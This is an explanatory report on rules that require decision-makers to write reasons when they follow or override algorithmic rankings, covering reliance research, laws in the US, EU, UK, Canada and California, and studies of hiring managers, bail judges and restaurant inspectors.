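# Requiring written reasons when decision-makers follow or override algorithmic rankings

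## What is a written-reasons requirement, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A written-reasons requirement obliges people who make decisions with advice from software to write down why they followed or departed from that advice. Employers use such software to sort job applicants, and public bodies use it to sort benefit claims or decide how much help a jobseeker gets. The person is usually there to catch the software's mistakes, and having to write down reasons is meant to help them catch more.

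A recruiter has 200 applications and ten interview slots. Software has scored the applications and ranked them from 1 to 200. The recruiter invites numbers 1 to 9 and number 40, and the employer's rules require a written explanation, but it is unclear which decisions the explanation must cover. Inviting number 40 clearly needs one, but the recruiter also departed from the list by rejecting number 10, who would otherwise have had a slot. The recruiter followed the list in the other 198 decisions, inviting nine applicants and rejecting 189.

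An *algorithmic ranking* is an ordering, score or recommendation that software produces to tell a person which candidates or cases to prefer. It can be a list of 200 names, a single risk score or just the word "approve". A decision-maker *follows* the ranking by deciding as it suggests and *overrides* it by deciding differently. A *reasons requirement* obliges the decision-maker to write down why they followed or overrode the ranking. A *one-sided* requirement applies to only one of these choices, usually overriding, so a recruiter who overrides the ranking for two of 200 applicants must explain two decisions. A *two-sided* requirement applies to both choices, so the same recruiter must explain all 200 unless the employer lets one sentence cover a whole batch of rejections. The stored result is the *reason record*, which may hold free text or a *reason code* chosen from a fixed list.

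### Whose explanation?

Three different texts can come out of such a decision, and people call all of them explanations.

Software can generate an explanation of its own score. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) discusses two common techniques, SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input, such as years of experience, raised or lowered a particular score. An explanation may help the recruiter check the score, but it can also make a bad score more convincing. The paper cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described to them. Their choices got worse when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, readable explanation.

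The decision-maker, not the software, writes the reason for the decision. The recruiter might write that the candidate ranked 40th ran a similar warehouse for six years under a job title that the software probably did not recognise. Analysing the score could not have produced that reason, because it relies on information outside the score. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, made an early proposal of this kind for US public agencies. Hearing officers, who decide claimants' appeals, would have to explain in detail their reliance on an automated decision and name the computer-generated facts or legal findings behind their own. This rule applied to decisions that follow the software, which one-sided requirements usually exempt. Citron separately proposed that the system keep an audit trail, a record of how it reached each result.

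Another kind of statement of reasons goes to the person affected, so that they can understand the outcome and challenge it. Such a statement can serve this purpose and still reveal little about how the decision-maker reasoned. In *Yonggao Pan v Minister of National Security (Trinidad and Tobago)* (2024), which involved no algorithm, a man facing deportation complained that the order merely cited sections of the immigration statute. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council (JCPC), Trinidad and Tobago's final court of appeal, held the order adequate. The grounds that mattered were plain facts the man already knew, such as whether he had been in prison and whether his permit had run out. The minister also had discretion not to deport him, and the court did not require any explanation of how the minister had used it.

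An official's written reasons can be text that an AI tool drafted. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan for unemployment benefit rulings in Nevada, meant to cut the time for each from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool drafts a recommendation, with its own analysis, from the hearing transcript and evidence. A human referee signs and issues the draft if they agree with it, or revises it if they disagree, in which case the state agency investigates the discrepancy. Either way, the claimant receives reasons and a copy is on file, but a referee who agrees need not have written any of them.

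### Four possible results

Judging whether written reasons help requires a standard for using a ranking well, which a count of overrides doesn't provide. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) sorts decisions by whether the recommendation was correct and whether the person followed it.

| | The ranking was right | The ranking was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed | Followed and right: a correct decision | Followed and wrong: the software's error goes through |
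| The person overrode | Overrode and wrong: the person spoils a correct recommendation | Overrode and right: the person repairs the error |

In a hypothetical example, two reviewers get the same 100 cases. The ranking is right in 70 of them, and each reviewer overrides it in 30. The bottom row shows the expected result for someone who picks the 30 overrides at random.

| | Followed and right | Followed and wrong | Overrode and right | Overrode and wrong | Correct decisions |
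|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 65 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 90 |
| Reviewer B | 45 | 25 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Overrides by lot | 49 | 21 | 9 | 21 | 58 |

An auditor who looked only at override rates would see 30% in every row. Yet reviewer A beats the ranking by 20 cases, while reviewer B would have done better to follow it every time. Schoeffer and colleagues show an even wider range in a ten-case example with a ranking of the same quality. When the person follows exactly seven recommendations, final accuracy can be as low as 40% or as high as 100%.

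The arithmetic behind this is short. The decisions that end up correct are the ones "followed and right" plus the ones "overrode and right". The recommendations that were correct to begin with are the ones "followed and right" plus the ones "overrode and wrong". Subtract the second sum from the first and the followed cases drop out:

final accuracy − accuracy of the ranking = share "overrode and right" − share "overrode and wrong"

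A person improves on the ranking only if more than half of their overrides are right. This is harder when the ranking is good, because there are fewer errors to correct. If the ranking is right in 90% of cases, only 10% of cases need correcting, so a person who overrides more than 20% of the time will do worse than the ranking even if they correct every error.

All this assumes yes-or-no decisions with a known right answer, but in recruitment the right answer is rarely known. The employer may learn how the candidate ranked 40th performs in the job, but will probably never learn how the one ranked 10th would have done. So in hiring, the four boxes are more useful for thinking about decisions than for classifying them.

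Reviewer A, unlike reviewer B, shows *selective reliance*, which means following algorithmic advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, describe it as how well a person's reliance tracks the quality of the advice, not how often the person defers. Other researchers call this appropriate reliance, but many have measured something easier. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed the experimental literature from 2018 onwards and kept 22 studies. They excluded several that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. They argue that agreement alone is weak evidence of appropriate reliance, because a person who merely complies with an accurate system will also agree with it often and do well.

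### Accepting too much, rejecting too much

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it against other information, partly because checking takes effort. Tao and colleagues point out that AI writing tools often present a batch of suggestions with a single question at the end, so users can accept everything with one click but have to evaluate and act on each suggestion if they want to choose among them. They are writing about students revising coursework, but the recruiter is in much the same position, because inviting the ten top-ranked applicants takes a minute while reading 200 applications takes days.

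The EDPS notes that a person may also hold back from overriding a system out of fear that it could later turn out to have been right. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes this in terms of blame. When responsibility falls on the algorithm, accepting its output looks safe and diverging from it looks risky.

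Some deference has nothing to do with psychology, though. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could change the category, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. An adviser who follows the algorithm because a manager has banned overrides is not biased, and requiring that adviser to write reasons would add paperwork without improving decisions.

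The opposite failure is unwarranted overriding, where the person rejects correct advice. Barot describes people who reject a system's suggestions on principle, and others who turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when the human forecasts they prefer are worse. Experts rely on algorithms less than novices do, which helps them override when they should but can also lead to overconfidence. An override can also reflect the person's own prejudice or favouritism. If a recruiter gave number 40 the slot because he went to the recruiter's old school, the process was less fair than following the list would have been.

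A safeguard against one of these failures can worsen the other. People can follow advice too often or too rarely, or fail to tell good advice from bad, and many safeguards change only how often people follow it. Suppose a reviewer follows 90 of 100 recommendations from the ranking above, which is right 70% of the time, and cannot tell which ones are wrong. On average, the reviewer accepts 27 wrong recommendations and makes 66 correct decisions. If a warning about the software's fallibility reduces the number followed to 80, the reviewer accepts 24 wrong recommendations on average, but makes only 62 correct decisions.

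*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a similar result from a randomized experiment with 400 people, though the advice came from a language model and involved no rankings. Participants answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. They then saw the model's advice and answered again. One group saw a disclaimer with the advice, another saw the uncertain parts highlighted, and a third got guidance that withheld the direct answer. The safeguards reduced reliance on wrong advice, but they generally reduced useful reliance too. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions.

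None of those safeguards was a written reason, but the same worry applies because writing a reason is a kind of cognitive forcing function, a step that makes a user stop and think before taking advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) lists cognitive forcing among the interventions that reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. That increase does not always happen. In the student experiment by Tao and colleagues, written justifications reduced the uptake of flawed suggestions without reducing the uptake of sound ones. Raees and Papangelis reviewed studies of interventions of all sorts and found mixed results. Appropriate reliance improved in seven studies and worsened in five, while six showed no explicit effect.

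A safeguard can also raise accuracy without improving anyone's judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow half of a ranking's recommendations at random and make 50% of decisions correctly, then imagine two interventions that each raise that to 60%. Under the first, people follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. Under the second, they follow 90%, and every override is a mistake. A trial that reported only accuracy would rate the two interventions equally. A reasons requirement could produce the second result simply by making overrides tiresome, and its sponsors might well consider it a success.

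### What the writing should achieve

Supporters of reasons requirements expect four benefits. The one lawyers mention most is better thinking. Reasons "concentrate the mind and impose a discipline", as the JCPC put it. 33 Bedford Row's *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*, a digest from a London barristers' chambers, quotes a stronger version from a ruling reported in 2000: a decision with reasons is "much more likely to be soundly based on the evidence". The judges were talking about courts and officials who decide without an algorithm, and experiments can test their psychological claim. Citron applied it to automation, expecting that officers who had to evaluate the basis of their decisions would be less prone to automation bias. Tao and colleagues argue that the extra step interrupts quick acceptance, and that putting a reason into words can show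 writers a gap in their own reasoning, much as students discover what they have not understood when they explain a lesson to themselves.

A written-reasons requirement is also meant to deter poorly justified decisions. A recruiter who would have to write "I know his father" may decide not to invite the applicant ranked 40th. This can work even if the recruiter has learned nothing new about the applicants, as long as they expect someone to read the reason. But that expectation can also lead a recruiter to drop a sound hunch that is hard to put into words.

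Written reasons also give reviewers and appeal bodies something to examine. In the 1993 case *Regina v Universities Funding Council ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery*, Sedley J observed that reasons can alert the recipient to "a justiciable flaw in the process", meaning one a court can act on. The court also thought that reasons for a group's decision could be artificial, which is a problem for employers that hire by panel. The remaining aim is to improve the software. The EDPS suggests that operators may have to explain why they rejected an output, and it recommends using audit findings to update the system. If thirty recruiters write that the software missed the same job title, the vendor can correct that error.

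Only better thinking and deterrence concern the quality of the decision when the recruiter makes it. Review can correct a bad decision afterwards, but only for applicants who find out and complain, and better software helps the next 200 applicants. A record of reasons may therefore be valuable to an appeal body even if writing it never changed a decision.

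## Where are such reasons already required by law or policy?

Some of the oldest duties to explain a departure from a ranking come from public hiring, where governments ranked applicants long before they had software to do it. Newer rules cover risk scores in parole and bail. The general laws on AI and personal data apply to far more employers and public bodies, but most require only that a person be able to disagree with the software, without having to write anything down.

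### Ranked lists in public hiring

Two American rules, one federal and one from Massachusetts, cover lists built from examination or assessment scores, not from predictive software. A hiring official working from such a list is still in much the same position as the recruiter with 200 applications.

Federal law gives a hiring preference to many veterans and some of their relatives, whom it calls preference eligibles. Under section 3318 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, an appointing authority (the official or office making the appointment) must file written reasons if it wants to pass over a preference eligible for someone who is not one. The reasons go to the director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, or to the head of the hiring agency. The recipient can demand more detail and decides whether the reasons are sufficient, and the appointing authority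 must comply with the finding.

The standard form, OPM's *Agency Request to Pass Over a Preference Eligible* (2011), combines reason codes with free text. The official ticks "qualifications" or "conduct", or fills in a separate part for medical grounds. An official who ticks either box must also explain the choice "specifically and clearly so that the significance is readily apparent". The explanation cannot be confidential, because candidates have a right to see it.

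Even a clear explanation could be rejected under the accompanying regulation, which FindLaw, a legal reference site, reproduces as it stood in January 2025. The reason had to be "proper and adequate", and the evidence submitted with the request had to support it. Until the ruling, the agency generally could not fill the post unless it kept another vacancy open for the veteran. A candidate who lost could not appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment appeals. Veterans with a service-connected disability of 30% or more have stronger protection. The agency must send them the reasons when it notifies OPM, they have 15 days to respond, and only OPM can decide.

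Congress re-enacted section 3318 in 2018, but the new version could not take effect until OPM issued regulations. OPM did so in *Reinvigorating Merit-Based Hiring Through Candidate Ranking in the Competitive and Excepted Service* (2025), which took effect on 7 November 2025 and gave agencies until 9 March 2026 to comply. Officials used to choose from the top three names for each vacancy. They can now choose from a longer list, whose length the agency sets in advance with a cut-off score, a number or a percentage.

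After the change, agencies still have to explain passing over a veteran. FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, reports that preference eligibles still come before other candidates with the same or a lower score unless the agency meets the pass-over requirements. The U.S. Code applies the same duty when agencies sort candidates into broad quality categories instead of scoring each one. The Postal Service's *627 Objection to or Pass Over of Preference Eligible* requires the appointing official to write down the reasons and get the human resources manager's agreement.

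The filing requirement in section 3318 protects veterans rather than the ranking itself. An official can choose the candidate ranked twelfth over the one ranked first without filing anything under that section if neither is a preference eligible.

Under Massachusetts General Court's *Section 27*, an appointing authority that appoints anyone other than the highest-ranked willing candidate must immediately give the candidate it passed over a written statement of reasons. The appointment takes effect only once it has done so. The statement must tell the candidate about the right to appeal to the state's Civil Service Commission within 60 days, and anyone can get a copy through a public records request.

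Before 20 November 2024 the statement went to the state personnel administrator instead. A 1996 case shows that this requirement could affect who was promoted. A town's selectmen, its elected executive board, wanted to promote a police sergeant named MacHenry to lieutenant, although he was not at the top of the list. According to vLex's *MacHenry v. Civil Service Com'n*, the state agency asked for a more detailed explanation. The selectmen dropped his promotion, chose the person ranked second and sent a detailed statement, which the agency approved. MacHenry, who was already working and being paid as a lieutenant, became a sergeant again. He argued in court that the agency could only receive the statement, not judge it. The court, in the opinion that Justia reproduces, thought this reading was too narrow.

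So a request for better reasons changed who got the job, though the case doesn't show which man would have made the better lieutenant. Later the state let some towns receive their own statements of reasons. An officer whom Hanover had bypassed challenged that practice in *Malloch v. Town of Hanover* (2015, Justia). Under the amended section, the reasons go to the bypassed candidate, who has the strongest motive to read them. But the employer no longer has to send them to the state, so outside review now depends on the candidate appealing.

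### What one appeal found wrong with the reasons

The Civil Service Commission's *Espino, David v. Boston Police Department* (2026) is an appeal of this kind. David Espino scored 87 on the police examination and ranked 90th among the candidates willing to serve. The department bypassed him and made conditional offers to 49 people below him on the list.

Its letter to him listed, with dates, five police reports from 2007 to 2019 that mentioned him. Three concerned overdoses he had witnessed, and two concerned police stops of cars he was in. The letter added that a college police force had also turned him down after finding that he had left several such matters out of his questionnaires.

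The department had to show that it had a reasonable justification and had reached it through an impartial and reasonably thorough review. The commission gives employers a good deal of deference, especially when they hire police officers, but it allowed the appeal on 5 March 2026. Espino had called for help in all three overdoses, and the commission considered this the kind of judgement a police officer needs. The department had assumed that he knowingly spent time with drug users but had never interviewed him about it. Its panel had also relied on an investigator's account of the college questionnaire without seeing the document.

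Most of the facts in the letter were undisputed, but the department had not done the work needed to connect them to a conclusion about Espino's judgement. An auditor who checked only that the letter was detailed and specific to the candidate would have passed it, and it took a hearing with witnesses to reveal the omission.

Employers win some bypass appeals. The candidate lost in *Kelley, Dylan v. Weymouth Fire Department* (2026), where the employer's reasons included an unstable work history and questionable decision-making. In *Perron, Jason v. Westfield Police Commission* (2025), the Civil Service Commission upheld one bypass for the rank of sergeant and overturned another because of procedural flaws and signs of bias.

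### Risk scores in parole and bail

New York's parole board decides whether to release people who have served their minimum sentence. Its members see scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates, among other things, how likely a person is to reoffend. Since 2017 a state regulation, 9 NYCRR 8002.2, has required the board to explain any denial of release that departs from these scores. The board must name the scale it departed from and give a reason specific to the person. A companion section requires the board to give the person written reasons within two weeks of the interview. The person can appeal within the parole system and then go to court, where the usual remedy for inadequate reasons is a new interview, not release.

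This duty covers only some overrides. The rule does not require a board to explain releasing someone with a high risk score, although that also departs from the tool. The board can also deny release without contradicting any score, because state law allows it to refuse if release would make the crime seem less serious. It can therefore accept that a person is unlikely to reoffend and still deny release because of what they did decades ago.

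Since 2017, New Jersey courts have used the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence before trial. Court staff combine the scores with other information to recommend whether and how to release the defendant. Under N.J.S.A. 2A:162-23, a judge whose release order goes against the recommendation must explain why in the release document, whether the conditions are stricter or more lenient than the staff recommended. The statute sets no specific penalty for a missing or poor explanation.

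In New Jersey, a judge who follows the recommendation to release does not have to give this explanation. A judge who orders detention must give written findings and reasons whatever the recommendation was, so for detention orders the state comes close to requiring reasons both for following the recommendation and for overriding it. The judge must give them because detention is a serious outcome, not because the judge disagreed with the software.

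### Data protection law and the Dutch guidance

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Rejecting a job application can be such a decision. An employer can avoid the restriction by having a person decide, as long as that person's involvement is more than token. Article 22 does not require the person to record a reason for following or overriding the software.

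An employer cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions merely by having a person make the final choice. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same logic, a ranking that recruiters almost always follow could count as an automated decision.

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a March consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), recommends that the people who check an algorithm's output have enough time, see information the algorithm lacks and are free to overrule it. It also suggests training them to justify "accepting or rejecting the outcome of the algorithm". This training goal covers both choices but does not call for written reasons. The final guidance, released on 23 July 2025, calls for genuine authority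 to override, documented policies and monitoring of override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

The draft also gives a reason for caution about demanding explanations. In one of its examples, an assessor interviews a job applicant and concludes that the applicant lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has scored the applicant's leadership at 9 from a cover letter. The assessor may start to doubt a sound impression simply because it is harder to explain than a number.

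Its other example is real and comes from the Polish job centres. The staff handbook said that the system recorded every change staff made, and fear of punishment meant they rarely overrode the algorithm. One adviser recalled a trainer, who had helped design the tool, warning staff not to correct the categories because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves". This is one person's recollection, and fear was not the only obstacle to overriding there, but it shows that staff can take a demand for reasons as an instruction to agree. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore recommends assuring staff that they can reject an output without negative consequences, while still checking the quality of their work. One way to check is to insert deliberately wrong outputs and see whether staff notice them.

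A law that requires human involvement but not written reasons can still create pressure to keep records, because the organisation may have to prove that the person did something. Advice from the Dutch regulator (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024) allowed public bodies to select cases by automated risk scoring without specific legislation if, among other conditions, they checked for discrimination and had a person meaningfully assess the selected cases. The Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, listed three serious concerns in its response to the regulator's findings. One was that human intervention after selection was sometimes not meaningful, or that the administration had not yet been able to show that it was. A short note in each file would have helped it show this, but a note written only to satisfy the regulator would not make the intervention meaningful.

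The UK has moved away from the EU model. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with four new articles, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Most such decisions are lawful if the organisation tells the people affected and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Rules for sensitive data, such as health records, are stricter. The Act does not require decision-makers to record a reason for following or overriding an algorithm's recommendation, but a public body can require one through its own software. The Home Office has done this for officials who reject an immigration tool's recommendations.

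### AI rules in the EU, Canada and California

The EU AI Act classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. Article 14 requires the software's makers to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. Article 26 requires employers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Neither article requires a written reason for following or overriding a ranking, so an employer could have a log showing that the software ranked a candidate 40th but no record of why the recruiter invited them.

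Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer or public body must then describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that follow a ranking as well as those that override it, but it applies only when someone asks, which may be months later. An employer that kept no notes at the time would have to reconstruct its reasons.

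Employers do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. These were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for employment systems is 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, not private employers. It covers systems that assist an official as well as those that decide alone, and sorts them into four impact levels. At the two highest levels a human must make the final decision, and the department must explain a refusal to the person affected. The directive does not require the official to record why they followed or overrode the system. Departments determine their impact level by completing a questionnaire, which includes questions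 about whether staff can override the system and whether the department logs the overrides. Such a log would show how often staff disagree with the system but might not include their reasons.

California has two sets of rules on automated decisions, and neither requires a written reason in each case. The Civil Rights Council's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The state privacy agency's regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part covering those decisions. That part applies only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It does not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information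 and has the authority to change the decision. A written reason would help a business show that this review took place.

### Where ordinary administrative law fills the gap

Public authorities often owe reasons for their decisions whether or not they used an algorithm, and this older duty can apply even when officials merely followed a ranking. Zußner (2026) gives a hypothetical Austrian example in *Case 3*. A public authority recruits teachers by algorithm, and a candidate, Caius, does worse than competitors he outranks. He can appeal on the ground that the authority did not adequately explain its reasons in the formal decision.

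The administrative court must then examine the facts and decide the matter itself, giving its own reasons rather than simply adopting the algorithm's result. If it cannot explain why Caius did worse despite his higher rank, it must declare the decision unlawful and replace it. The reasons must explain why this case came out as it did, but they need not include the source code or a general account of how the system treats similar cases.

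The duty to give reasons attaches to the formal decision, so it applies whether the decision-maker follows or overrides the ranking. Its weakness is timing, because in Zußner's example no person has to think about the case until it reaches the court, which happens only if the candidate appeals.

The table compares the rules as of late 2026. "Reason" here means a recorded reason for the decision or for departing from the ranking.

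| Rule and status | Who must record a reason? | Trigger | Who reads it? | If it is missing or poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal pass-over rule; revised version in effect since November 2025 | Appointing authority | Passing over a preference eligible for someone who is not one | OPM or agency head; the candidate can see it | The agency cannot pass over the candidate |
| Massachusetts bypass rule; current text since November 2024 | Appointing authority | Appointing anyone but the highest-ranked willing candidate | That candidate; the commission on appeal | If missing, the appointment has no effect; if poor, the candidate can win an appeal |
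| New York parole regulation; since 2017 | Parole board | Denying release against a risk score | The person denied; appeal body and courts | A court can order a new interview |
| New Jersey bail statute; since 2017 | Judge | A release order that goes against the recommendation | Prosecution and defence | No specific penalty |
| Austrian administrative law; in force | Public authority, then the court on appeal | Any formal decision of this kind | The person affected; the court | The court replaces the decision |
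| GDPR Article 22; since 2018 | Nobody | None | Nobody | Token involvement brings the decision under Article 22 |
| EU AI Act; employment duties from December 2027 | Nobody under Articles 14 and 26; employer or public body explains under Article 86 | A request from a person the decision harms | That person | The person can complain to a national authority |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act; since February 2026 | Nobody | None | Nobody | Without meaningful involvement, the safeguards for automated decisions apply |
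| Canada's directive; last amended in 2025 | Nobody for following or overriding; the department explains refusals | A refusal at the higher impact levels | The person affected | Government compliance measures |
| California privacy regulations; compliance due by January 2027 | Nobody | None | Nobody | Without real human review, duties to notify people and offer an opt-out can apply |

### Green's objection

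In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) set out to test an assumption behind rules that require only human involvement. He collected 41 documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents on contested American risk tools used in criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by their central demand. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful".

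Green objects that nearly all the evidence suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to avoid, because on a literal reading any nominal human involvement is enough, and most high-stakes public systems already have a person making the final decision. Discretion helps only if officials can tell good advice from bad, and he cites research in which they mostly could not. None of the seven documents precisely defined meaningful input, though they implied that officials should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh other information. Green points out that judges have long had the power to disagree with risk scores and have often used it in harmful ways.

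He argues that such policies also cause harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe to adopt and by letting the agency and the vendor shift the blame for its errors onto the official who failed to catch them.

California has since defined human involvement, and the definition's three parts closely match the ones Green found implied in the earlier documents. This answers his complaint about vagueness but not his complaint about people's ability to oversee algorithms. He does acknowledge contrary evidence on ability from an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

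A reasons requirement partly answers the objection. It makes rubber-stamping easier to detect, and in Massachusetts it gave Espino something to contest. But an official who cannot tell that a score is wrong may still miss the error when required to give written reasons. The requirement could also worsen the blame problem Green describes, because the official's name would be on a justification for the software's mistake.

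Green would move the main duty to justify from the official to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get approval after public review. An agency that planned to rely on written reasons would therefore have to show in advance that officials use the algorithm's advice better when they must write reasons.

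## How good are people's choices to follow or override a ranking?

To show that written reasons help, we need to know how well people use an algorithm's advice when nobody asks them for reasons. Researchers have studied this in hiring, bail, restaurant inspection and child welfare. None of these studies tested a reasons requirement, so their results are a baseline for judging one.

An employer that picks the candidate ranked 40th over the one ranked 10th rarely learns how the 10th would have done. Researchers who study overrides always have to work around this missing information, and how far to trust their results depends largely on how they do it.

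### Hiring managers who made exceptions

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, which they could not disclose but liken to data entry, test grading or call-centre work. An algorithm rated applicants green (48%), yellow (32%) or red (20%) based on their answers to an online questionnaire. Managers saw the ratings and could hire whomever they preferred. After the firms adopted the test, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people.

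The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms, because the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training. New hires stayed about 25% longer after a workplace adopted the test, so it evidently contained useful information.

An exception meant hiring someone with a lower score while someone with a higher score went unhired. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants apply, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. Three greens remain unhired, so the yellow hire counts as three exceptions. The worst choice, hiring both reds and a yellow, would have produced 19. The manager's exception rate is therefore 3/19, or about 16%. The average in the data was 22%.

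Among managers at the same workplace with similar applicants, a rate of exceptions to the test's ranking one standard deviation higher (roughly ten percentage points) went with job tenures about 6% shorter. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful that the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with hires who stayed longer. Hoffman and colleagues therefore infer that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

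The firms' data did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where a green applicant turned the job down. This is less likely in applicant pools with at least as many greens as jobs, and the result held when the researchers kept only those pools. They could also partly make up for the missing comparison, because some applicants whom a manager passed over in one month got a job there later. They compared these applicants' tenure with that of the lower-scored person hired first. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, though this estimate is imprecise. Greens passed over for a red stayed roughly 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed roughly 12% longer.

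Among the roughly 62,000 workers with data on output per hour, there was no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. This is evidence against the possibility that managers were accepting shorter tenure to get faster workers.

This is direct evidence from hiring, but it describes averages, and some of the exceptions were surely right. The comparison with passed-over applicants also includes only those who were eventually hired. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's own impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs with more complex tasks.

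### Bail judges and the people they detained

Bail is easier to study than hiring in one respect, because the law can give judges a single, measurable goal. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges were supposed to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, which meant missing court or getting arrested again before trial. An algorithm scored these risks and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

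A judge may override the algorithm simply because she is more lenient than its designers. To set leniency aside, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those defendants with the 80% who had the lowest risk scores:

effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate if the same share had gone free in order of risk score

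A positive number means the judge did worse than the algorithm. With the release rate fixed, overrides come in pairs, as they do for the recruiter with ten interview slots. A judge who detains someone the algorithm would have released must also release someone it would have detained.

The second rate is partly unknown because judges detained some low-scoring defendants, who then had no chance to miss court. The researchers estimated it using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift. All the judges therefore saw similar defendants, and some released nearly everyone with a low score.

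Suppose one judge releases 80% of a low-scoring group, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. A second releases 90%, with 13% misconduct, and a third releases 98%, with 13.8%. A straight line through these points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimated misconduct rate for the whole group, including the people whom some judges detained.

By this method, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and on average their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random, though that figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm.

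The researchers also estimated that 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct if the judges had released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those the judges did release. Taken at face value, this means the judges were detaining people who posed less risk than those they released, but the gap is barely larger than the standard error.

These results depend heavily on the extrapolation. Without any assumption about how detained defendants would have behaved if released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be from 0% to 98%. A more cautious analysis extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each score and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that. The share was still at least 87%.

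The estimates for individual judges are too noisy for the court to tell reliably which ones it should trust, but the differences between judges reflected more than luck. After allowing for statistical noise, judges' performance in the first half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with their performance in the second half.

### Inspectors with a better list

*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) evaluated a pilot in a US city's restaurant inspection department. In early 2016, each inspector listed the restaurants they planned to visit. The city added restaurants chosen by two algorithms, shuffled the combined list and asked the inspector to work down it. One algorithm used only each restaurant's average number of past violations. The other was a more complex model that also used data from the review site Yelp. Inspectors knew that the city's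 data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but not that algorithms had picked them.

The inspectors visited 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, and they favoured their own choices. They visited 58% of the restaurants that they alone had ranked in the top 20, but only 27% of those that one algorithm alone had ranked there and 29% of those that the other alone had. Yet the algorithms' picks averaged about five more violation points than the inspectors' own picks, which averaged 6.8. A minor defect counts as one point and a serious risk of food poisoning as five. The simple algorithm did about as well as the complex one.

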